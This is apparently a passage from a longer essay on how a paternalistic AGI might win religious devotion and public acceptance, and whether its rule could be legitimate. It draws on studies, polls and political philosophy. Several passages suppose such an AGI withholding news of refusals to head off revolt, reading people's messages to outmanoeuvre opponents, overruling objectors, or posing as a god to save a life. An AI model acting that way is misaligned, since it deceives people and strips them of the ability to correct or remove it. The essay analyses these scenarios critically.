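In 2024, a chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI avatar of Jesus in its confessional booth as part of an art project, and recorded about 900 conversations. Marco Schmid, a theologian there, told the journalist Hani Richter that he was most surprised by how seriously people took it. Some even thanked the avatar. That year, Justin Lester, a pastor in California, built a chatbot that turns his sermons into material for study groups.

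ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes GitaGPT, where avatars of the Hindu god Krishna give advice based on the Bhagavad Gita. Its founder, Vikas Sahu, says he gets hundreds of messages about how helpful it is, but this is weak evidence of how many people use it.

These services require little more than typing a question, and users who worship through them are worshipping Jesus or Krishna, not the software. But users can confuse the software with the deity. Sahu says he trusts GitaGPT because it is based on the word of God, and asks, "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" A language model can misquote the Gita, however, and a user who thinks as he does would have no reason to check.

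### How devotion could lead to obedience

Weber used the term "charismatic authority" for authority that rests on faith in the ruler as a person. Followers obey because they believe the leader has exceptional or superhuman qualities, whether or not that is true. An AGI could acquire this kind of authority in several steps.

Religious devotion to an AGI might begin with knowledge that seems beyond human reach. The AGI might, for example, predict a river's height to the centimetre three weeks ahead, using methods no engineer can follow. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, points out that nobody double-checks a cheap calculator's multiplication, and argues that people may come to trust a superintelligence just as completely. He calls the result a "technocratic theocracy". The paper presents no data, and its comparison has a weakness, because people can check a calculator's answers and have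 done so for decades, but they can't look up whether a town by the river ought to move.

People may also see good or bad luck from an algorithm as a sign of favour or disfavour. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, wrote in 2020 about social media users who said they had been "blessed by the algorithm". Typically, a platform had shown their work to a large audience, or an app had offered them good jobs. Some were surely joking, but Singler argues that such phrases reflect an implicitly religious way of thinking about AI. An AGI that allocated flats and jobs would give people many more reasons to feel blessed or cursed.

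The AGI then mentions a song that the neighbour's mother used to sing, which it found in an old letter, and the neighbour takes this as a personal revelation. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, the religion scholar Shipley (2026) observes that a charismatic leader's followers usually recognise his authority as a group, whereas a chatbot can win authority with one person at a time by adapting to each user. He cites recent work that calls this "generative charisma", but notes that AI has no creed or congregation so far and that most users don't think of it as religious.

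The neighbour then finds other people who have received signs. They give themselves a name and start meeting on Sundays. The same AGI wrote to all of them, so its messages contain similar images, and the members take the similarity as independent confirmation. The spiral groups may have made this mistake. Once most of her friends belong to the group, she would risk losing them by admitting doubts.

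Sacrifice could help keep the members together. In 2003, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler compared 83 American communes, most of them from the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices of their members, such as giving up certain foods or contact with outsiders, tended to last longer, but secular communes did not show this pattern. Such demands may put off people who are not committed and convince others that the members are sincere. If ten families gave away their boats and moved uphill because the AGI had told them to, other families might start to think that their faith was justified.

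Finally, interpreters appear. The AGI's messages differ from person to person, and some are hard to understand, so members begin asking one woman what the AGI wants instead of asking it directly.

Some people would drop out at each step. If half of those who reached each of these five steps took it, about 94 of the town's three thousand residents would complete them all. That would be a small congregation, but it could fill every council meeting. Existing groups show signs of the earlier steps, but there is much less evidence of members making large sacrifices together for an AI or obeying people who speak for it.

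### Experiments on faith and machines

Existing religious faith might make people readier to follow an AGI, even without a new religion. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants. People who were thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations, on matters ranging from food to mutual funds and dental procedures. Karataş and Cutright suggest that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are fallible, so they rely less on human advice. They also found support in data on the use of automated financial advisers by 53,563 people in 21 countries.

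The result has not held up well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments and found no reliable effect. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists correlations between 0.00 and 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why their results differed. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggested that the effect depends on how well participants follow the instructions and what they already think of AI. For now, there is little reason to think an AGI could win people over by mentioning God.

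Religious people may still be more likely to ask an AI for guidance. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in 2025. The more often people prayed and attended services, the more often they asked chatbots for moral advice, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Religious practice therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The link seems to exist mainly because religious people seek moral advice from many sources, and partly because they see chatbots as more of a moral authority than other people do. General respect for authority explained nothing more once the researchers allowed for these factors. This is fairly reassuring, since someone with many advisers can compare their answers. But the surveys measured everything at the same time, so they cannot establish cause and effect.

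People are less impressed by robot clergy than by human clergy. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues studied 398 visitors to Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar preaches. They gave each visitor 1,000 yen and the option to donate any of it to the temple. Of those who had heard Mindar, 68% donated, compared with 80% of those who had heard a human preacher. The researchers did not assign visitors to the two groups at random, and Mindar's listeners were less likely to believe in God, but a difference remained after the researchers controlled for this.

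They followed this with a randomised experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where 239 visitors heard the same sermon from either a robot or a human, depending on the day. The robot's listeners donated less. They also rated the preacher's credibility 1.15 points lower on a five-point scale, and the temple's 0.8 points lower. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a third experiment, in which 274 American Christians read a sermon online and found it less credible if they thought an AI had written it.

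Jackson and colleagues explain these results with a theory that people learn from those who take risks or make sacrifices for what they profess. For example, someone who says a blue mushroom is safe is more convincing if she eats it. A priest can fast or give up marriage, but a robot has nothing to give up. This would handicap an AI that preached an existing religion, though perhaps not one that people took to be a god, because worshippers don't expect a god to prove its faith. Mindar also delivers the same 25-minute sermon every time, so the Kyoto result is weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI that knows each listener personally.

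### What devotion would do in the town

Devotion could lead people to comply with the AGI without police. In the earlier drainage ditch example, 30% of households comply without fines if the weight they give to the AGI's perceived legitimacy is 3, and 10% if it is 1. The table shows what happens if some households become devout enough to clear any ditch.

| Devout households | Weight among other households | Compliance without fines |
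|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 30% |
| 20% | 3 | 44% |
| 20% | 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 1 | 55% |

If a fifth of households are devout and nobody else minds, compliance rises to 44%. If the others find the cult repulsive and their weight drops to 1, compliance falls to 28%, slightly lower than before anyone was devout. With a fifth devout, compliance rises only if the others' weight stays above 1.25. The devout might also volunteer to patrol the levee at night.

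Believers might disagree about which version of the AI to obey. Weber saw that a charismatic movement faces a crisis when its leader dies and must be replaced. Every update to an AI could cause a similar crisis. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, some users felt that their companion was no longer the same being, and a church could split over whether the updated AI is still the one it worships. If half the believers followed the old version's evacuation plan during a flood, they could block a road that the new version had assigned to everyone else.

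People who interpret the AGI's words for others would gain power too. In principle, anyone could ask the AGI what it meant, but devout people might not dare, and an interpreter could tell them that it gives doubters only the answers they deserve. She could then order a family out of a house that her cousin wanted, in the AGI's name, and might even believe that the AGI wished it. Publishing all of the AGI's orders would help people spot false ones, but only if they checked.

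The AGI's mistakes would also be harder to find, because believers may not see them at all, whereas people who fear punishment see them but hide what they know. If the AGI opened the wrong sluice and flooded forty cellars, believers might decide it was teaching the owners something. Uyar notes that believers accept disasters from a god as serving a greater good. He imagines a trusted superintelligence that decides to have a hundred named people killed to benefit future generations, and thinks some of the public might accept the decision.

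People can catch errors in what today's religious chatbots say by checking other sources. Richter reports that Josh Fixler, a rabbi in Houston, played his congregation an AI-generated sermon in 2023 and later concluded that its quotation from the medieval scholar Maimonides was made up. Singler recalls a chatbot Buddha that listed five noble truths instead of four. If a religion were founded on the AGI's own words, its followers would have no older scripture to check them against.

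Repeated failure might still end people's devotion to an AI, since Weber thought that charismatic leaders lose their authority if they keep failing their followers. The best-known evidence to the contrary is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Leon Festinger and colleagues described a small American group that expected a great flood in December 1954 and, when none came, began to seek converts more eagerly. But Thomas Kelly, who examined archived papers from the study, argued in 2025 that the group had dissolved and its leader had recanted. If he is right, believers may be less stubborn than many people assume.

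### Hostility from other faiths

Judaism, Christianity and Islam forbid the worship of anything but God, so an AGI that accepted worship would antagonize many people who might otherwise tolerate its rule. In 250, the Roman emperor Decius ordered people throughout the empire to sacrifice to the gods and obtain a certificate to prove it. Some Christians refused, and officials imprisoned or killed a number of them. An AGI that relied on devotion might likewise need a large police force to control nonbelievers, even if it needed none to control believers.

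The Catholic Church has begun to set out its position. Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching), on 15 May 2026, and the church released it on 25 May, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Boston Pilot's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026) reports that Leo compares building an AI future that excludes God to building the Tower of Babel. He also warns of idolatry, but of profit rather than machines. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note the Vatican published in 2025, addresses worship more directly and cautions against putting something people have made in God's place.

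One of Leo's objections would apply to a paternalistic AGI even if nobody worshipped it. He says a "more moral AI" is not enough if only a few people decide what is moral, and he wants communities to keep the chance to participate and ask questions. An AGI could partly meet this objection by consulting people, but not if it kept the final say about what is good for them.

Religious leaders might also see AI as competition. In an experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences, and those who read about AI expressed weaker religious conviction. The experiment tested for a temporary effect, so it doesn't show that people would leave their churches.

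Some believers would be friendlier to an AGI. Lester, the Californian pastor, thinks AI is part of the "greater things" that Jesus said his followers would do. Churches like his might accept an AGI that ran the pumps and helped with Bible study, as long as it did not ask people to pray to it. Catholics have already made a similar distinction. Zheng and colleagues recount that an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of launch after a public backlash.

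### Whether a benevolent AI should refuse worship

A benevolent AGI would have good reasons to refuse worship. If someone obeys it because she thinks it cannot be wrong, her obedience rests on a false belief, and she might well change her mind if she saw a list of its errors. Worship would also make those errors harder to find, give more power to the people who interpret what it says, and alienate people who worship something else.

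One argument for an AGI accepting worship is that people are entitled to choose their religion. A worshipper may find comfort in praying to the AGI, and correcting her for her own good sounds paternalistic. But the AGI could say that it is a machine and decline to act as a god without interfering with her liberty, because she could go on praying. It would interfere if it closed her group's meeting hall, or secretly changed what she read until she lost her faith.

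The choice is harder if pretending to be a god would save her life. Suppose the flood is three days away and she will leave only if a god commands it. An AGI that valued survival above everything else would give the command. But it would be deceiving her, so she would not be complying voluntarily, and if other people found out, they would have less reason to believe its ordinary warnings.

People might keep worshipping an AI even if it told them not to. Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, told a Canadian interviewer in 1967 that he was a mortal man, but many Rastafarians continued to regard him as divine. The Indian philosopher Jiddu Krishnamurti was more successful. Members of the Theosophical Society had raised him to be a "World Teacher" and formed an organisation around him, the Order of the Star. In 1929 he dissolved it in front of about 3,000 members and gave back property that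 supporters had donated, though people still came to hear him speak until shortly before his death in 1986.

An AGI could follow Krishnamurti's example by turning down gifts, giving believers no better flats than anyone else, and stating publicly that nobody speaks for it. It could also answer every prayer with a list of its recent mistakes. These steps might not end the devotion, because the AGI would still predict the river better than anyone in the town, and the neighbour might take the list as proof of its humility.

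## How the public might react

A small group of devout followers could fill a council meeting, but whether a country accepted an AGI's rule would depend on everyone else. Pollsters have mostly asked about parts of the idea, such as whether an AI would make better decisions than politicians. Support ranges from more than 50% to less than 4%, depending on the part.

### Who should decide

In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) put questions about AI and democracy to 1,103 people in 69 countries. Their answers varied a great deal with what the AI would do:

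| Statement or arrangement | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| An AI could make better decisions for me than my elected representatives | 36.6% |
| An AI should apply existing rules quickly, instead of a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |
| An AI could represent my arguments | 26.6% |
| Common ground that an AI identifies should be the basis for new rules | 13.5% |
| An AI could attend a meeting in my place | 9.5% |
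| An AI should make community decisions for me | 3.7% |

At most about a tenth of the people who thought an AI would decide better wanted it to decide. The most popular arrangement, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they make the decision themselves.

Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so much of the resistance seems to be to having anyone else decide. A paternalistic AGI could not overcome that resistance by being wiser than human officials. CIP also told people to assume that an AI decides more accurately than humans do, and 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. That objection is about who is entitled to decide, so an AI's greater accuracy does not answer it. However, some people may not have believed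 that the AI would be more accurate, and may have pictured a chatbot that makes things up.

CIP recruited its participants online, and 67% of them were under 35. It says the results do not represent any country's population. People who answer online surveys probably know AI better than most people do, which may raise support. Having so many young participants may lower support, at least in the United States, where younger adults were more worried about AI than older ones in recent polls.

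The survey also suggests that people would welcome AI that helps them take part in decisions. Nearly half said that one of the main reasons they stayed out of community decisions was that their view would change nothing, and 77.2% would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household. A resident of the flood plain might welcome a report on how each levee plan would affect her street, and still insist on voting on the plans.

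### Trust in chatbots and seats in parliament

An earlier CIP figure seems to point the other way. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in the fourth round, in 2025, trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. In the same round, 38% thought AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives.

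These results are easy to mix up. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* has a heading that says people trust chatbots more than their representatives, but the finding under it is about who would make better decisions. So the 58% are not people who think an AI would govern better, let alone people who want one to govern. A tenant can trust a chatbot to explain her lease honestly without wanting it to set her rent.

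CIP also found that people trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. A chatbot's popularity might therefore do little to make people accept an AGI that they see as a company's tool, even if it talks in the same friendly way.

Two older European surveys by IE University in Spain had similar problems with wording. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* describes the first, a 2019 survey of eight countries. A quarter of respondents, and about a third of those in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, would have preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. But far more, 70%, wanted politicians to take strong measures to curb automation.

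Researchers at IE University asked people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Support was 51% among Europeans and 31% in Britain. In 2021 the university announced that half of Europeans wanted to "replace national MPs with robots", but the question was about replacing only some of them. The remaining human members could outvote the algorithm or abolish its seats. Some respondents might also have said yes mainly because they liked the idea of fewer politicians.

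Both surveys came before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable AI, so the results are better evidence of how Europeans felt about their politicians than of how they would now feel about an AGI.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

Americans have become wary of AI while using it more. In a September 2026 poll, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

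Taken literally, those eight in ten want the government to prevent a paternalistic AGI, because it could overrule the people it governs. Many of them may be picturing a hostile machine, though. A Minnesota truck driver brought up the film *Terminator* in an interview with the Associated Press. He might feel differently about a benevolent AI. But people living under a paternalistic AGI could not observe its intentions directly, and would have to judge them from its record and from what it and its makers told them.

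Fear of a hostile machine is common. In a Public First poll of 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Warnings from AI company staff made headlines that week, which may have raised the numbers. But The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% still saw a high risk of human extinction in an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post.

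People's answers about what to do about AI depend on the options a poll gives them. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Public First asked the same question in five other countries, where support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. The people who wanted a pause agreed that AI is already good enough, while those who wanted to continue expected significant benefits. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development down but not stop it, a view with no obvious matching option in the Public First poll.

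Much of the opposition is conditional. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 17% of Americans said nobody should ever develop AI at the level of a human expert. Another 40% wanted to halt development until someone had proved such AI safe and controllable. An AGI that had run flood-control pumps for ten years without a flood might satisfy some of that 40%. However, that record would show that it was competent but would be much weaker evidence that people could still control it.

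Voters already doubt that they could. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. (That 58% has no connection with CIP's.)

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives the clearest evidence that people can use AI without wanting to obey it. Researchers surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 through an online panel weighted to match the population. Of these, 72% had used a major AI tool and 27% used one every day. The researchers asked who should decide which people get a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier slot for medical treatment. In each case, fewer than one in ten would leave the choice to AI alone, and about half (from 45%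 to 54%) wanted to keep AI out of it altogether. A paternalistic AGI would want to get all five of these decisions right for people's sake.

### An AI minister and two AI candidates

A few people have tried putting an AI into public office. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Earlier that year, it had started as an assistant that helped people get documents on the government's website. Rama promised it would make government tenders free of corruption. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and protested noisily when the government played a speech by Diella in parliament.

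Albanians had little chance to accept or refuse Diella. The last parliamentary election was in May, before the appointment, and a presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for its work. In December, a court put the head of the state agency that had built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether officials there had rigged tenders. Even Albanians who thought software could not take a bribe had reason to ask whether the people who wrote and ran it were honest.

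Two candidates put the idea of giving AI a role in government to voters in 2024. One of them, the businessman Steve Endacott, stood as AI Steve in Brighton Pavilion in Britain's general election. He would have sat in parliament himself, but voters would have shaped his policies by talking to an AI version of him. He came last with 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total.

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot named VIC make all the decisions. OpenAI cut off his access to the tool he had used to build VIC because its rules prohibited using the tool for political campaigning. He won about 3% of the vote in the primary.

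Neither chatbot's election result is much evidence of how people would react to AI rule, because independents with little money and an odd idea usually do badly. Voters could also compare the chatbots with human candidates, and neither chatbot had managed anything before. An AGI that had already managed a city's buses and hospitals for years would be a more serious candidate.

### Why average opinion does not settle the outcome

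People often wait to see what others do, and when they do, a poll can be nearly useless as a forecast. For example, a town might accept an AGI's rule even if a poll had found that only 3.7% of its residents wanted an AGI to run their affairs.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in a 1978 article on threshold models of collective behaviour. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. If 100 people who might riot have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window alone. That is enough for the second person to join, and the two of them are enough for the third, until all 100 have joined.

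If the second person's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper might report the first event as a riot by a violent mob and the second as vandalism by one disturbed man, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Acceptance can spread in the same way. Suppose the AGI offers to manage the money, repairs and medical care of 100 households on one street, and each household will accept once a certain number of others have. If those numbers run from 0 to 99, with a different number for each household, all 100 eventually accept. If the household that needed one other to go first needs two instead, only one household accepts. A pollster who asked beforehand which households would accept immediately would find one in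 either case.

In a country of millions, one cautious person would hardly matter, because somebody else would have nearly the same threshold. But a small change in how widely thresholds vary can still decide the outcome. Suppose the average threshold is 25% of the population and thresholds follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation (a measure of their spread) is 12 points, about 2% of people join unprompted and the total stops at about 4%. If it is 13 points, a difference too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect, nearly 3% join unprompted and almost everyone follows.

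Some people would refuse to join regardless of what others did. If everyone who told CIP that an AI should never set the rules meant it, at most about a third of the people in its survey would accept the AGI's rule. But people can be wrong about what they would do once most of their neighbours had joined, particularly if the AGI's members got their roofs repaired within a day.

Revolt works the same way, as in Kuran's account of sudden revolutions. Suppose the AGI governs the street and orders all 100 residents to leave. The first will openly refuse even if nobody else has, the second will refuse after seeing one refusal, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99. Each refusal prompts the next, so everyone refuses and the order fails. But if the AGI finds the second resident a flat near her sister, and she now wants to see two refusals before she joins in, only one person refuses. The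 AGI's kindness to her has prevented the revolt. The other 98 are as angry as before, but the AGI might well take their silence for acceptance.

An AGI ruler could also change what people see. Residents can only respond to refusals they know about, so an AGI that ran the local news could prevent a revolt by not reporting the first refusal. It could also speed up acceptance by telling each household how many of its neighbours had already signed up. If the numbers were true, people would disagree about whether this was useful information or pressure.

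The starting point also matters. Suppose every household on the street will sign up only if at least half of the others have, and will leave only if at least half of the others have left. Nobody will sign up if nobody has yet, but everyone will stay if an earlier council enrolled them all by default. Either outcome could occur with the same people holding the same opinions, so universal membership would be poor evidence that they preferred it.

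Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone can see everyone else and that thresholds stay fixed, whereas people mostly watch friends and colleagues, and a bad flood could change everybody's threshold overnight. Thresholds are also much easier to work out after a riot than before one. An AGI with access to people's messages might estimate thresholds better than any pollster, which would give it an advantage over anyone trying to organise against it.

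### Acceptance, division and refusal

Broad acceptance is most likely if an AGI starts with help that people already want and can easily give up. In CIP's ninth survey, 46.7% of people chose help from an AI for decisions on local services, while 35.8% chose help from a human. The AI's lead was larger for everyday administration. A household can try such help at little risk, so its threshold for accepting it is low. Who signed up first would also matter. Neighbours might follow a retired nurse and a plumber but hold back if the first to sign up were people who worshipped the AGI.

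Distrust of politicians would also help the AGI. The Los Angeles Times reports that about four in ten Americans trust neither major party to handle AI. People who feel that their vote changes nothing lose less by giving it up. But someone who thinks politicians are corrupt may assume that an AI those politicians installed is corrupt too.

A society is likely to divide if people take their cue only from their own side. Suppose there are two groups of 50 people, and each person accepts the AGI once a certain number of others in their own group have. If these thresholds run from 0 to 49 in the first group and from 1 to 50 in the second, everyone in the first group accepts the AGI and nobody in the second does, because nobody there will go first. Half the population accepts, but each group is unanimous, even though their thresholds differ by only one.

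Americans' confidence in AI has already shifted by party. Rutgers reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, those figures were 44% and 56%, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. This quick reversal suggests that people were reacting to who supported AI as much as to AI itself. If one party brought an AGI to power, the other party's voters might reject it for that reason, and religious opponents might join them.

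A divided public would be awkward for an AGI because many of its services cannot be limited to the people who accept them. If half of a town accepted its flood plan and the other half kept their sluices shut, both halves could flood. The AGI would have to either exclude the objectors' land from the plan, which would make everyone worse off, or overrule them.

General refusal is more likely if people see the AGI as somebody else's tool. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. An AGI that arrived by announcement, put many people out of work in its first year and offered no way to leave would confirm both suspicions. A visible disaster could also lead to general refusal, because it would give supporters of both parties a reason to refuse at the same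 time. They already share some common ground, since 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want the government to regulate AI strictly.

People might still use the system even if they disapproved of it. In the October poll that The Pulse of NH describes, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. In the same poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about the technology. A town could therefore vote against the AGI by a large majority and keep following its advice on the pumps. To make their refusal effective, residents would also have to give up that advice, and the first to do so would lose its benefits without knowing whether anyone else would follow.

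## Whether accepted rule would be legitimate and could be ended

Suppose the town on the flood plain votes four to one to let the AGI govern it. The vote is good evidence that most residents think the AGI has a right to rule, but it doesn't show that they are correct. Even if the AGI has that right on the day of the vote, it might lose it once the residents can no longer reverse the decision.

### The case for obeying

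Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the one most favourable to an AGI. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer is that a ruler earns authority by serving the people it directs. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions that the ruler has to meet:

- People act better on the reasons they already have if they follow its directives than if they don't.
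- The matter is one where acting on those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The ruler bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons.

The AGI could easily meet all three conditions when it sets the pumps, because the water engineer wants dry cellars, the AGI's settings keep them drier than hers would, and few people care about choosing pump settings for themselves. Under the second condition, the AGI would have no authority to choose a woman's husband, even if it could choose better than she could, because Raz thinks that people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships. The third condition would rule out an order to clear the ditches if the AGI gave it only to look busy before an election.

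On this theory, a ruler can have authority over some people and matters but not others. Raz's example is an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety because she knows more about it than the government does. Hardly anyone could claim this exemption under an AGI. Its authority could therefore extend further than any human government's, limited only by the value of deciding for oneself. In the override calculation, v stood for this value. Raz treats the value as a matter of fact, so an AGI that set v too low would lack authority even if it believed its figure was correct.

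The town's vote adds little legitimacy. Kirby explains that in Raz's theory, consent can give authority to a government that would otherwise just fall short, but not to one that serves people badly.

In 2006, Raz added that people must be able to know that a ruler meets the conditions for legitimate authority. Under this requirement, an AGI that nobody could check would have no authority, however well it governed. Kirby argues that Raz can't keep the requirement and also defend, as he does elsewhere, a government that promotes the true good among citizens who have false beliefs about it. Without the requirement, even Asimov's Machines, which ruled in secret, could have had authority.

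Residents could check the AGI without following its reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that on Raz's theory they could judge it by its track record, as long as they could assess that record independently. This is easy for pumps, because anyone can see whether a cellar is wet, but much harder for a school policy whose effects take thirty years to appear and which shapes the people who will judge it.

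### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) argues that knowing best doesn't give someone the right to command. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to take his cigarettes. Estlund thinks authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is an expert on how to live. Many of the people who told the Collective Intelligence Project that humans should decide may have had a similar objection.

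In a related criticism of Raz, Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the authority of a democratic decision can't come entirely from how sound such decisions tend to be. If he is right, an AGI that made sounder decisions than the town council would not automatically have the council's authority.

Estlund's own book contains a good reply. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger never agreed to obey her, but it would be wrong for him to refuse her authority, so Estlund thinks he is under it. An AGI that sent half the town over the hill during a flood could claim the same authority over a driver who would otherwise block the main road.

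This reply supports orders that protect other people, especially in an emergency. It doesn't obviously cover the fisherman who wants to stay by the river at his own risk, because he may wrong nobody by refusing to leave. So an AGI could answer Estlund's objection to its orders about evacuation routes and levee repairs and still have no right to move the fisherman for his own good.

### Rule that people cannot understand

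Suppose two streets both need a new sluice, and the AGI builds one of them first. When the other street asks why, the AGI explains that it based the choice on ten million simulated storms. In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that such decisions threaten legitimacy even when they turn out well. "Algocracy" is his word for government by algorithm. He thinks people should be able to understand the decisions that govern them and take part in making them, and that they can do neither if they can't follow the reasoning.

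Seth Lazar likewise argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that people must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it if necessary. Rost adds a difficulty about equality, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Christiano. If citizens are entitled to see that their government treats them as equals, the AGI must treat both streets fairly, and people on the second street must be able to tell that it does.

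One reply is that people already obey institutions they don't understand. Few citizens could follow a central bank's economic models, but most accept its interest rates. Rost answers that a parliament can monitor the bank, judge its results and take its powers away. With an AGI, that relationship might reverse, because the AGI would understand the parliament far better than the parliament understood it.

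An AGI could instead limit itself to rules that people can follow. In the shared-resource game, a simple rule did about as well as the AI it imitated, and players preferred it. This reply is weaker if the simple rule does much worse than the AI. For example, a hundred more people might die in a flood if the AGI had to replace its incomprehensible plan with one that residents could understand. Danaher considered other remedies, including human review and technology that would help people understand more, but doubted that they would be enough.

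### A kind master

The residents would be unfree by the standard of Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), even if the AGI never made a bad decision. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with a person arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master might do as he likes all day, but only because his master lets him, and he would be wise to keep the master in a good mood. A widow who can stay in her house only as long as the AGI thinks it best is in a similar position.

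Interference doesn't dominate a person who controls it. In a later example of Pettit's, a man gives someone the key to his drinks cupboard and tells them to return it only at a day's notice. The keyholder keeps him from a drink tonight, but on terms he set himself. Pettit wants citizens to share this sort of control over their government equally. Rost thinks that better institutions would not be enough to secure it against a superintelligent ruler, and that solving the problem requires new moral theory.

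Defenders of a machine guardian can reply that states dominate people too. A state can tax, conscript and imprison its citizens, and it can change its laws. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky hoped for something that would set better background rules and then withdraw, partly because people are happier when they direct their own lives. If such a system could only stop assaults and the building of dangerous weapons, people would be subject to less arbitrary power than they are now, because it would protect them from violent husbands and secret police.

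Whether a system that can stop every assault "could do nothing else" depends on its goals. It needs to see almost everything and act almost everywhere, so it would be physically able to do far more. If its goals restrain it only as a kind master's character restrains him, Pettit's objection still applies. If people could verify that the goals can't change, the goals would be more like an external constraint, and the objection would lose much of its force. But people would then be unable to correct a mistake in the rules.

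Some of Pettit's critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether someone has the power to interfere. By their standard, people under a reliably restrained AGI could be almost entirely free. They would still need an estimate of its reliability from a source other than the AGI.

A background system of this kind would hardly be paternalistic, so even if it left people free, that would not justify an AGI that closed quarries and moved widows.

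### Signing liberty away

Even a unanimous vote might not make permanent rule legitimate. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill denied that people may sell themselves into slavery. He argued that society respects a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and selling himself would give up all his later choices, so liberty can't require that he be "free not to be free". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), John Locke had earlier set a similar limit, holding that consent cannot give a ruler the power to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" subjects.

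Mill's argument counts against giving an AGI power forever, but not against giving it power for five years. Permanent rule is also harder to justify by a vote than by a contract, because the vote would bind the 20% who voted against it and children who aren't born yet.

One reply is that people often make irreversible choices, such as having children, and that someone under a benevolent AGI would keep far more choices than a slave does. She might have more than she does now if the AGI made her healthier and richer. Mill could answer that she would have those choices only as long as the AGI allowed them.

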